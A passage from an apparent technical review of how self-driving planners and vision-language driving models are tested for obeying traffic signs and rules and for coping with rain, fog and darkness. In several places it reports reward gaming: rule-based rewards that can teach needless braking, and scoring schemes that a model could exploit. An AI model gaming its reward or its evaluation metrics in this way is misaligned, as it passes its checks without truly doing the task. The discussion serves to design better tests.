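| Priority | 55.5% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18.5% |
| Speed | 96.3% | 17.5% | 98.8% | 18.8% |
| Obstacles | 83.8% | 5.6% | 89.4% | 11.9% |
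| Routing | 65.6% | 23.4% | 98.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 72.8% | 15.4% | 90.3% | 28.9% |

The fall from 72.8% to 15.4% is good evidence that the fine-tuned planner uses the signs. The routing result is less clear, because the planner still obeyed about half of the signs when it couldn't identify them. One likely reason is that whenever two routes lead to the destination in these scenes, the shorter one is forbidden, so a planner could learn to take the longer one without reading the signs. Adding scenes where the shorter route is allowed would show whether the planner has learned to do this.

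### Disobedience and failure to arrive

On the full set of 5,800 test scenes, the fine-tuned planner broke the sign's rule in 198 episodes, or 3.4%. In another 1,430, or 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. So it usually failed because it crashed, left the road or got stuck. For one routing sign, compliance was 100% but the joint score was only 36%, because the car collided in 37.5% of episodes and left the road in 28.5%. The planners with built-in rules also complied in at least 94.3% of episodes but had joint scores of 64.3% to 80.0%.

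The remaining violations were concentrated where the car has to deal with other road users. Compliance was about 81% at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts, which together accounted for over a third of all violations.

The compliance rates of 96.6% on the full set and 90.3% on the 580 repeated scenes can't both be right if they were counted in the same way. Even if all 198 violations on the full set had been in priority scenes, compliance in those scenes would have been 83.5%, but it was only 71.4% in the priority scenes that were repeated. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and Smirnova and colleagues don't explain it, so it's safest to compare the 90.3% only with the 28.9% from the same scenes.

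### Driving score as a guide to obedience

Smirnova and colleagues also used TrafficSignBench to check whether planners with higher driving scores obey signs more often. Across the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one, the rank correlation between driving score and joint score was −0.20. With nine planners, the correlation would have to be about 0.7 in either direction to pass the usual significance test, so they could infer almost nothing about a planner's joint score from its driving score.

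Five of the nine planners are versions of IDM, so the sample is narrow. CaRL had the highest driving score of the standard planners and the lowest joint score. The fine-tuned planner is first on both measures, but among the other eight the correlation between the two scores is about −0.70. The slower IDM variants reached fewer destinations, which presumably lowered their driving scores, but they did better on speed and priority signs.

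Collision rate correlated much more strongly with the joint score, at −0.93, so planners with fewer collisions tended to have higher joint scores. But it had almost no relation to the routing scores, because a car can drive the wrong way down an empty one-way street without hitting anything.

### A stop-sign test with camera images

Luo and colleagues tested one rule, stopping at stop signs, on two vision-language-action models from 2025, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, which both receive camera images. They made 3D reconstructions of real nuScenes street scenes and inserted stop signs and crossing traffic. Initially, AutoVLA stopped in the 5 metres before the line in 10% of cases, and ReCogDrive in none. After four rounds of training on such scenes, the rates were 89.7% for AutoVLA and 66.7% for ReCogDrive. These rates appear to come from predicted paths, so they don't show how the models would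 drive through a whole junction.

They also included scenes in which the stop sign applies to a different road and the car should keep going. A model that brakes at every stop sign it sees will fail these scenes. AutoVLA braked unnecessarily in 3.6% of them after training and ReCogDrive in none. TrafficSignBench's two-route scenes lack this kind of control.

A driver at a stop sign has to stop at the line and give way to crossing traffic, so a test that measures only one of these can miss a failure in the other. ReCogDrive learned to stop at the line, but the rate at which it gave way hardly changed, from 58.8% to 59.2%.

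### The Highway Code as a reward

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA trained with rule checkers based on the UK Highway Code. It is built on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general VLM from 2025. The VLA takes a front camera image, the car's speed and other readings, and a route instruction, and outputs a throttle value, a steering value and a written explanation.

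The researchers first fine-tuned it to copy about 20,000 examples from an automated driver in CARLA. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out different actions and moves towards those that earn a higher reward. For every image, the process works as follows:

1. A second VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, turns the image into a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the road is wet or a pedestrian is waiting to cross. This model is not trained further.
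2. A logic program uses these facts to decide which rules apply and how strict they are.
3. The driving model proposes four actions, and a simple motion model calculates where each would take the car a moment later.
4. The checkers decide whether each action satisfies the rules that apply.

There are three checks. For safe speed (Rule 125), the limit is the lowest of four values, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. For following distance (Rule 126), the required gap is

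$$D = D_0 \cdot \max(m_1, m_2, m_3, m_4)$$

where $D_0$ is the normal stopping distance and the four multipliers reflect traffic, visibility, road conditions and the type of vehicle. If a wet road doubled the distance and poor visibility multiplied it by 1.5, the car would have to leave twice the normal gap, because only the largest multiplier counts. The Highway Code doesn't contain this formula, which is the researchers' own interpretation of the rule.

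The third check, Rule H, covers situations where pedestrians and cyclists have priority, such as at a zebra crossing or when the car turns into a road that someone is crossing. The car passes if it begins to slow down as required. The check ends too early to show whether the pedestrian gets across.

The reward for an action $a$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r + 0.05\,\frac{m}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

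where $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_r$ is +1 for a satisfied rule and −1 for a broken one, $m$ is the number satisfied, and $a^*$ is what the automated driver did. The last term penalises actions that differ from the automated driver's.

Suppose all three rules apply and the automated driver kept the throttle at 0.5 although a pedestrian was waiting at a zebra crossing. If the model copies this, it satisfies two rules, breaks one and gets $0.333 + 0.033 - 0 = 0.37$. If it cuts the throttle to zero and satisfies all three, it gets $1 + 0.05 - 0.25 = 0.80$. The reward can therefore teach the model to slow down where the driver it copied did not.

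### Results of the Highway Code training

Dagda and colleagues compared the supervised model with three versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. The three methods (GRPO, GDPO and Dr. GRPO) differ mainly in how they scale the rewards when comparing the four actions. The researchers tested the models on about 3,600 CARLA images that were not in the training data, without having them drive. Rule scores run from −1, if the model broke the rule every time the rule applied, to +1, if the model always obeyed.

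| Measure | Supervised | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Safe speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

The supervised model had an overall pass rate of 92.9% even though it never slowed down when the priority rule applied. That rule was presumably active in few of the images, so these failures barely lowered the overall rate. After reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, the model passed every priority check. Following distance improved least, and its score of 0.80 means the model still broke that rule about one time in ten.

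The supervised model is a weak baseline. Its throttle error was nearly half of the full range, so it hadn't learned to copy the automated driver well. Reinforcement learning then trained it for 15 more passes, with a reward that included copying that driver. Dagda and colleagues don't compare the result with a model that had the same extra training but no rule reward, which would show how much the rules contributed.

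They trained versions with one of the three rules left out of the reward, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. Their figures support this for following distance, where violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the rule. But learning to give way seems to have depended on all three rules, because violations of the priority rule rose from zero to 6.1% without that rule, 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule.

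### Training on the rules used for testing

Dagda and colleagues used the same three checks to reward the model and to test it. Training a model on the law it has to obey is reasonable, but the checks only approximate the law. A model trained to satisfy them may learn behavior that breaks the law but still passes, and the same checks can't detect this, even on new images.

The reward could encourage needless braking, because slowing down helps a car pass all three checks and no part of the reward measures whether it completes its journey. On straight roads, the Dr. GRPO model braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two versions. Some of this braking was surely right, but the test can't show how much was unnecessary because none of the checks penalises slowing down for no reason.

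Luo and colleagues found the same problem in a separate test, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. When they trained ReCogDrive without control scenes, in which no pedestrian appears, its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4%. But its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.67 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 is normal driving, because it had learned to brake whenever the parked vehicle appeared.

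A reward can be designed to discourage this. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a needless stop carries the same penalty as running a red light. *HAD* (2026), another driving model, keeps the rewards for different aspects of driving separate, on the grounds that a model can exploit a single combined reward. Neither method removes the need for an independent test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that fixed rules also tend to miss behavior such as whether a car gives way at the right moment.

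TrafficSignBench has a milder form of the same weakness, because the checkers that score the fine-tuned planner also selected its training drives. But its joint measure requires the car to arrive, so constant braking scores poorly, and the scenes without sign identities separately test what the planner learned.

### When a VLM supplies the facts

In TrafficSignBench, the checker gets the identity of the sign from the simulator. Dagda and colleagues rely on a VLM for many of the facts, so its mistakes affect the verdict. If the VLM misses a pedestrian at a zebra crossing, the priority rule doesn't apply, and no violation is recorded when the car drives on. Suppose the VLM detects 80% of waiting pedestrians and the car gives way only to those. The reported compliance rate would be 100%, but the true rate would be 80%.

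The two models may also make the same mistakes, because both belong to the Qwen family and the other VLM supplied facts for the driving model's written training examples. If the driving model misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the judge may well miss them too, and the test would then leave out some of the most dangerous cases.

Mistakes in the other direction are also possible. Dagda and colleagues report that the supervised model kept to a safe speed on icy roads only 43.6% of the time, and that reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. But they describe collecting their data in clear and rainy weather, so the VLM most likely mistook some wet roads for icy ones. If so, the model learned to slow down on roads that the VLM labelled as icy, few of which may have had any ice.

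CARLA records the true road conditions and pedestrian positions, so the researchers could have measured the VLM's accuracy, but they don't report it. Using the VLM only for training and CARLA's records for the final test would have kept the VLM's errors out of the results.

The model would also need to control the car during the test, because better predictions on fixed scenes can come with worse driving. In Luo and colleagues' pedestrian test, training on fixed scenes raised the share of AutoVLA's predicted paths that avoided a collision from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when the model controlled the car in simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of episodes, up from 35.6% before the training. Further training in closed-loop driving reduced the collision rate to 12.3%.

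## Artificial rain, fog and darkness added to camera images

A model that stops for a sign in clear weather may miss the same sign in fog. The simplest way to test this is to take a clear photograph that already has questions and answers, add fog with software, and ask the model the same questions again. Researchers call this kind of artificial change to a sensor input a corruption. The street, the traffic and the correct answers stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the added fog or from chance. Recordings of real fog don't allow as direct a comparison, because a foggy drive also differs from a clear one in its traffic and its questions.

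### How a program adds weather

Most methods blend the photograph with an artificial layer. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, give this formula for fog:

$$I' = (1-\alpha)\,I + \alpha \cdot 255 \cdot M$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and $I'$ is its brightness after the change. $M$ is a random cloudy pattern with values between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the opacity of the fog, chosen at random between 0.4 and 0.8 for each image.

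Suppose the white stop line at the wet junction has a brightness of 220, the asphalt has a brightness of 40, and $M$ is 0.9 around the line. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the line becomes 224 and the asphalt 116, so the contrast between them falls from 180 to 108. In thicker fog, with $\alpha = 0.8$, they become 228 and 192, and the contrast falls to 36.

Xie and colleagues simulate rain by drawing blurred streaks across the image, and snow by blurring random specks so that they appear to fall. They simulate darkness by lowering the brightness and adding the kinds of noise a camera sensor produces in low light.

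A severity level is a fixed group of settings for such a program. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, use three levels for camera images:

| Weather | Setting | Easy | Mid | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Density of streaks | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Fog | Preset strength, with a grey mask | 1, 10% | 3, 30% | 5, 50% |
| Snow | Preset strength | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Darkness | Strength of darkening | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

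The levels rank images only within one kind of weather, so hard rain and hard fog are not necessarily equally difficult. The levels also don't correspond to measured rainfall or visibility.

The fog that Liao and colleagues add to lidar scans is easier to relate to real weather. Its three settings are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06. If these are the usual attenuation values per metre, visibility is roughly 3 divided by the setting, or 600, 150 and 50 metres. Visibility at the highest setting would then be about at the threshold in the rule described earlier, which limits cars to 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres.

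### What the added weather leaves out

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The formula above has no term for distance, so a stop sign 16 metres away and a lorry 100 metres away lose the same share of their contrast.

Drawing rain streaks over an image of a dry street doesn't add headlight reflections to the road or drops to the lens. Some benchmarks add these effects as separate corruptions. DriveBench, for example, has a "water splash" setting that draws droplets on the image, and Mammen and colleagues add glare as a bright spot at a random position. In real rain, a camera image may contain streaks, droplets and reflections at once.

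Adding artificial weather to an image doesn't change the traffic either. On a real wet road, other drivers may slow down and leave larger gaps, and tyres have less grip. This also weakens the assumption that the correct answer stays the same, because keeping the same speed may be right on a dry street but wrong in heavy rain. The method is therefore better suited to questions about what is in the picture than about safe speed. Benchmarks made from real bad-weather recordings, such as ObsDriveBench, avoid some of these problems.

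### DriveBench with and without images

Xie and colleagues presented DriveBench at ICCV 2025, a computer-vision conference. They tested 12 VLMs from 2023 and 2024. Ten are general models, and two, DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins, are fine-tuned for driving. This DriveLM-Agent uses a different base model from the version described at the start.

The benchmark has 15 corruptions. Five concern weather or light (rain, fog, snow, darkness and excessive brightness), and the other ten imitate faults such as a splashed lens, a failed camera or heavy video compression. Xie and colleagues took 200 moments from the DriveLM dataset, each with six camera images, and made one version of every image for each corruption. With the clear originals, this gives 19,200 images. Of the 20,498 questions, 1,261 are about clear images and 19,237 are about corrupted ones.

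In a text-only control, the model received the same questions with completely black images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 200 multiple-choice questions about whether another road user is turning left, going ahead or turning right.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow | Dark | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 59.0 | 63.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
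| InternVL2 8B | 56.5 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 23.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 55.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 17.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 40.0 | 45.5 | 46.5 | 35.0 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| Humans | 93.3 | 80.0 | 33.3 | 80.0 | 53.3 | – |

GPT-4o scored slightly higher in fog than on clear images, but it scored about the same with no image at all, so its score in fog doesn't show that it could see through the fog.

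The human results cover only 15 of the 200 moments, so each answer changes the score by about 7 percentage points. Still, people went from 14 correct answers out of 15 on clear images to 5 in fog. Guessing among three options would give the same score, so the fog evidently hid most of what they needed.

Results were similar on open-ended questions, where a language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. On questions about what the car should do, GPT-4o scored 75.8 on clear images, 76.6 in fog and 73.2 with no image. It scored highest, 84.1, when some cameras had failed and their images were black. Qwen2-VL 72B, a large open model, scored 61.3 on clear images and 68.2 in fog.

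GPT-4o got 25.5% of questions about the car's own next movement right on clear images. Each question has four options, so this was no better than chance, and bad weather could hardly lower the score.

The image mattered for some tasks. When asked to predict what other road users would do, DriveLM-Agent scored 44.3 with clear images and 4.7 with no image. Phi-3.5's score fell from 45.1 to 9.7 when the images were darkened, close to the 4.9 it scored with no image. These averages are less reliable because only 61 of the questions involve prediction.

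### How models score without seeing

One reason is the imbalance described earlier, in which "going straight" is the right answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, another driving dataset, where most actions are stopping or going ahead.

DriveBench uses a more balanced set, but some imbalance remains. LLaVA-1.5 scored exactly 50% in every condition in the table, apparently because it always chose "going ahead". Half of the right answers must therefore be "going ahead", so a model can score 50% without using the images. GPT-4o scored only 9 points above that on clear images.

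The questions also contain clues, because each one identifies the road user by camera and by position in the image. In one example, the road user is near the centre of the rear camera's view. Qwen2-VL 72B, given a black image, answered that the road user was going ahead and cited its central position. The answer was correct and could reasonably be guessed, since a vehicle directly behind the car is likely to be following it. The judge gave this answer 75 points, the same as the answer based on the real image.

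Automatic marking of open answers adds to the problem, because a common method, ROUGE-L, measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. On the planning questions, DriveLM-Agent scored 53.1 with clear images and 46.8 with no images, while GPT-4o scored 6.5 with clear images. Fine-tuning had taught DriveLM-Agent to phrase its answers like the references, which raised its score far more than the images did. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving VLM, rejects text-similarity scores for this reason and relies on multiple-choice questions and model judges.

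A language model used as a judge can compare meanings, but it can still give a plausible guess a high score. DriveBench used GPT-3.5 as the judge and gave it the reference answer and, for some questions, a short description of the important objects. On some open questions, an answer could earn up to 30 of the 100 points for conciseness, clarity and grammar.

In one planning example, the correct action was to maintain speed. With the real image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign, advised stopping and scored 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, advised slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. Both answers recommended the wrong action, but the judge gave 10 of the 40 points for the action to the first answer and 30 to the second.

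Xie and colleagues found that the judge's scores also depended on how much context it was given. One answer received 86 points when the judge had only a marking scheme and the reference answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the objects as well. The added context helped, but the judge still had no access to the image.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. Xie and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer, because its success suggested that a single image contained enough information to answer them. They also kept some that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer. This selection probably gives GPT-4o an advantage over the other models. It should also exaggerate the effect of bad weather on GPT-4o, because some of its right answers on clear images would have been lucky guesses that it was unlikely to repeat. GPT-4o's scores hardly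 fell, which is more striking given this bias.

### What models do when told about the weather

Models can often recognise bad weather. When Xie and colleagues asked them to identify the corruption, GPT-4o was right about weather and light 57% of the time, and Qwen2-VL 7B was right 77% of the time. But the models seldom mentioned the corruption unless asked. When water splashes obscured the view, most of the answers shown listed traffic lights and pedestrians that weren't visible.

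When the question named the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 points in fog and 13 in darkness, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by 14 and 21. Some answers were now that the image was too poor to tell, which the marking counts as wrong. A good weather test should score these answers separately, because a car that detects poor visibility is safer than one that guesses.

This also complicates the text-only control. When given black images, Phi-3, InternVL2 and DriveLM-Agent scored below the 33% expected from guessing, possibly because they often declined to answer. InternVL2's drop from 56.5% to 23.5% therefore doesn't prove that it relied on the clear images. It may guess whenever it receives a picture and decline only when the picture is black. A useful second control would show the model a clear photograph of a different street. If its score stayed the same, it probably wouldn't be using the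 image.

### Correcting a loss for the text-only score

LLaVA-NeXT is the only model in the table whose score fell in fog, from 55.0% to 44.0%. The absolute loss is

$$55.0 - 44.0 = 11.0 \text{ points}$$

and the relative loss is

$$\frac{55.0 - 44.0}{55.0} = 20\%$$

This makes it seem that the model kept four fifths of its ability. But it scored 34.5% with no image, so the clear image added only 20.5 points. The share of this contribution that the fog removed is

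$$\frac{s_{\text{clear}} - s_{\text{fog}}}{s_{\text{clear}} - s_{\text{text}}} = \frac{55.0 - 44.0}{55.0 - 34.5} \approx 54\%$$

By this measure, the fog removed more than half of what the model gained from seeing.

The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead the 50% that a model gets by always answering "going ahead", LLaVA-NeXT scored only 5 points above it on clear images and below it in fog. For GPT-4o, the correction can't be usefully calculated because its text-only score is slightly higher than its score on clear images, so the test doesn't show how well GPT-4o sees in fog.

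Small differences also need caution. GPT-4o's gain of 2 points in fog amounts to four questions out of 200.

### Newer models in added fog and glare

The DriveBench scores are for models that are now two or three years old. No one appears to have published a rerun of the full benchmark, including its text-only control, with the leading models of 2026.

In *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general VLM from 2025, on similar questions in a competition. They say that their system kept 96% accuracy under severe corruption. This is weak evidence of how well the model sees, because their prompt included a list of the objects in the scene, taken from the human annotations in nuScenes, which a car in fog would not have. The list gave each object's type, its distance and often whether it was moving,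 for example a pedestrian moving about 10 metres away. They also drew boxes around the objects in the images. Their accuracy over all questions was 67.4%, so the 96% presumably refers to a narrower set.

Mammen and colleagues tested five newer models on different questions. Four are VLMs, including DriveFusionQA, which is specialised for driving. The fifth, Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, is a VLA that can also answer questions. None has more than about 10 billion parameters, so the results don't cover the largest models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests and 1,117 questions about objects in nuScenes images.

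| Model | Theory, clear | Theory, fog | Theory, glare | Objects, clear | Objects, fog | Objects, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 38.0 | 35.2 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 37.2 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 45.1 |

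Fog and glare made almost no difference on the theory questions. This resembles the DriveBench results. Without a text-only score, though, it isn't clear whether the models coped with the fog and glare or answered mostly from the text of the questions.

Glare reduced most scores on the object questions, by nearly 13 points for Qwen3.5. The models that lost accuracy were presumably using the image, since glare turned part of it white. Fog had a smaller effect, possibly because it leaves outlines visible, whereas the centre of the glare erases them.

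Mammen and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Qwen3.5 on the object questions, the error was 49.5 points on clear images and 63.4 in glare. If the model was always overconfident, its average confidence was about 92% on clear images and 93% in glare, even though its accuracy was nearly a third lower in glare. A car that relied on this confidence to decide when to slow down would get no warning that the model had become less accurate.

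They then tried a method that emphasises the parts of an image the model attends to most. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the theory questions by 7.8 points in fog and 7.4 points on clear images, so it did little to reduce the model's sensitivity to fog. On the object questions, it lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy in both clear conditions and fog.

### Predicted paths in added weather

Xie and colleagues note that their findings about written answers may not apply to models that output a path. Liao and colleagues tested such models on RoboDriveBench, which adds weather to nuScenes camera images and lidar scans. In this open-loop test, the models predict a three-second path for each of 5,689 frames under each corruption.

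Liao and colleagues' results for DriveVLM include some odd patterns. The original model is not public, so they built their own version from its published description, using LLaVA-Interleave, a general VLM from 2024, and trained it only on nuScenes. The scores below are for this version, which may differ considerably from the original. On clear images, the rebuilt version had an average trajectory error of 0.69 metres and a collision rate of 0.29%.

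| Weather | Error, easy | Error, mid | Error, hard | Collisions, easy | Collisions, mid | Collisions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.79 m | 0.78 m | 0.75 m | 0.44% | 0.47% | 0.48% |
| Fog | 0.79 m | 0.81 m | 0.82 m | 0.42% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Snow | 0.81 m | 0.85 m | 0.92 m | 0.50% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Darkness | 0.82 m | 0.79 m | 0.94 m | 0.49% | 0.47% | 0.54% |

In hard darkness, the error rose to 0.94 metres, 0.25 metres (36%) more than on clear images. As the rain got heavier, the error fell from 0.79 to 0.75 metres, but it stayed higher than on clear images, and the collision rate rose slightly. The fall in error therefore doesn't show that heavy rain helps the model.

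The simplest explanation is chance, since a difference of 0.04 metres is small and the rise in collisions from 0.44% to 0.48% is only about two frames out of 5,689. Another possibility is that denser streaks don't hide more of the information the model uses, in which case the severity levels are in the wrong order for this task.

The model may also rely less on the image when the image gets worse. It receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, which is often enough to predict the path over the next three seconds. Ignoring a confusing image could reduce the average error while making the model more likely to hit something that only the image shows. Testing the model with black images would help decide between these explanations, but Liao and colleagues don't report such a test.

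OpenEMMA, another model they rebuilt on the same VLM, shows why this control matters. Its error was 0.95 metres on clear images and 1.09 metres at all three levels of darkness. It was also between 1.06 and 1.10 metres when they left the images clear and altered only the written prompt. The error rose by about the same amount whatever the disturbance and barely changed with severity, so we can't learn much from it about the model's sight. The cause may be some difference between the clear test and all the others.

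### When relative loss misleads

Liao and colleagues measure robustness with a ratio, which for trajectory error is

$$\text{MCL2} = \frac{e_{\text{weather}}}{e_{\text{clear}}} \left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{n}\right)$$

where $e$ is the average error, $n$ is the number of frames, and $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number for which the model produced no usable path. Ordinary averages leave those frames out, so a model could improve its score by failing on the hardest ones. In hard darkness, their DriveVLM had 9 invalid outputs, which gives

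$$\frac{0.94}{0.69}\left(1 + \frac{9}{5689}\right) \approx 1.36$$

or 136%. The penalty is mild. A model that produced no path for a tenth of the frames would have its ratio raised by only a tenth, although a car without a path can't drive.

Liao and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for collisions, and it can make a safer model look worse. In fog, averaged over the three levels, UniAD's collision rate rose from 0.13% to 0.56%, a ratio of 431%, while OpenEMMA's went from 0.58% to 0.57%, a ratio of about 100%. But the two models were about equally likely to collide in fog, and UniAD was much safer in clear weather. Liao and colleagues conclude from such ratios that models with language are more robust. They also cite a ratio of 908% for UniAD in "extreme weather", but that figure is for motion blur. Publishing the clear and bad-weather rates next to the ratio would help prevent readers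 from mistaking a higher ratio for a higher collision rate.

Liao and colleagues' own model, RoboDriveVLM, can use lidar and radar as well as cameras. The extra sensors helped a lot in hard fog, where the model's error was 0.44 metres with them and 0.75 metres with cameras alone. They didn't help in hard darkness, where the error was 0.91 metres with them and 0.89 metres without, even though the model still had a clear lidar scan of the street. Darkness doesn't affect lidar, so Liao and colleagues left those scans unchanged. They reduced the model's collision rate in hard darkness from 0.46% to 0.32% by first adapting it on 32 test samples. This adaptation needs no labels, but it gives the model practice with the test conditions, which a car driving into a sudden fog bank wouldn't have.

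## Tests on recordings made in real bad weather

Recordings of real drives in bad weather contain the spray, reflections and cautious traffic that artificial weather leaves out, but they are scarce. *XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an official US estimate of about 745,000 weather-related crashes and 3,800 deaths a year. It describes the datasets commonly used to test weather robustness as limited in scale, diversity and realism. Its own benchmark is for object detectors, but since 2025 researchers have also built several for VLMs.

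### What real recordings cost

A real drive through snow has no matching recording of the same scene in clear weather, so real recordings don't allow the direct comparison that artificial weather does. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), for example, pairs each clear scene with fog, rain and snow versions generated from the same photograph.

Recordings made in bad weather can also differ from clear-weather ones in place and traffic. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes 7,000 frames of winter driving, all recorded in the Region of Waterloo in Canada. If a model does worse on them than on clear nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore, the drop may be due to differences in the cameras, the roads and the habits of other drivers as well as the weather.

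The correct answers are also harder to establish, because fog obscures the scene for the annotator as well. If it completely hides the stop sign at the wet junction, an annotator who has only the photograph would record that there is no sign. A model that gave the same answer would get full marks, even though that answer would send the car across without stopping.

Benchmarks use different methods to keep their answers reliable when bad weather obscures the picture. In ObsDriveBench, the people checking the answers also see lidar and radar data and the known 3D positions of objects, so they can tell that something is there even if the camera missed it. AD2-Bench relies on agreement among at least three experts, who check each basic answer about what is in the picture. WeatherReasonSeg leaves out questions about objects that were hard to make out, which keeps the answers reliable but also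 removes the cases in which the weather does the most harm.

### What ObsDriveBench asks

*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses K-Radar, a collection of synchronised camera, lidar and radar data from real drives. The drives cover normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog, by day and by night. The benchmark has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 test frames, and another 14,000 questions for training. Because VLMs accept only images, Yan and colleagues drew the lidar and radar measurements as pictures of the scene from above.

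The questions test three abilities:

- **Knowing what can be seen.** Every object has a label for each sensor: 2 if it is fully observable, 1 if partly and 0 if not at all. In heavy snow, a pedestrian might be 0 for the camera, 1 for lidar and 2 for radar. The model has to give the level for one sensor, say which sensor shows the object best, or judge whether the sensors agree.
- **Locating objects.** The model matches an object in the camera image to its position in the view from above, checks whether the two views are consistent, and works out which road users might get in the car's way.
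- **Choosing safely.** The model identifies the greatest risk, picks a fallback action such as slowing down, and judges whether a proposed path is safe.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for 11 of the 15 models that had no training on these questions. The models date from 2024 to early 2026. The last three columns split the safety score into its parts.

| Model | Visibility | Location | Safety | Finding the risk | Cautious action | Judging a path |
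|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 79.7 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.8 | 46.6 | 71.8 | 55.1 | 99.5 | 60.3 |
| ReCogDrive (VLA) | 38.2 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 52.5 | 96.3 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 67.5 | 55.1 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| Perception-R1 7B | 49.4 | 56.3 | 67.5 | 50.2 | 98.6 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
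| Alpamayo-1.5 (VLA) | 14.3 | 32.6 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 99.6 | 42.5 |
| InternVL3 38B | 40.8 | 47.4 | 57.9 | 42.9 | 80.7 | 49.8 |
| ReasonDrive (driving VLM) | 41.3 | 76.8 | 46.5 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 41.4 |
| Dolphins (driving VLM) | 36.1 | 29.4 | 34.7 | 19.1 | 30.8 | 54.7 |

Visibility was the weakest ability for 14 of the 15 models. On questions about a single sensor, 11 of them scored between 34% and 47%. If the options are the three levels, guessing would give 33%.

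### Caution without knowing where the danger is

Twelve of the 15 models chose the right fallback action more than 90% of the time, but none identified the main risk in more than 68.3% of cases. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models choose cautious actions without recognizing what is dangerous.

Even the first half of that conclusion may be too generous, because the right action in poor visibility is presumably nearly always the cautious one, and a model could score close to 100% by always choosing it. Alpamayo-1.5 chose the right fallback action 99.6% of the time but answered only 14% of the visibility questions correctly, so it is very unlikely to have based its caution on a judgement of what it could see. Adding scenes in which slowing down is wrong, like the control scenes in Luo and colleagues' stop-sign test, would show whether a model is judging the conditions or is cautious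 by habit, and a text-only control would also help.

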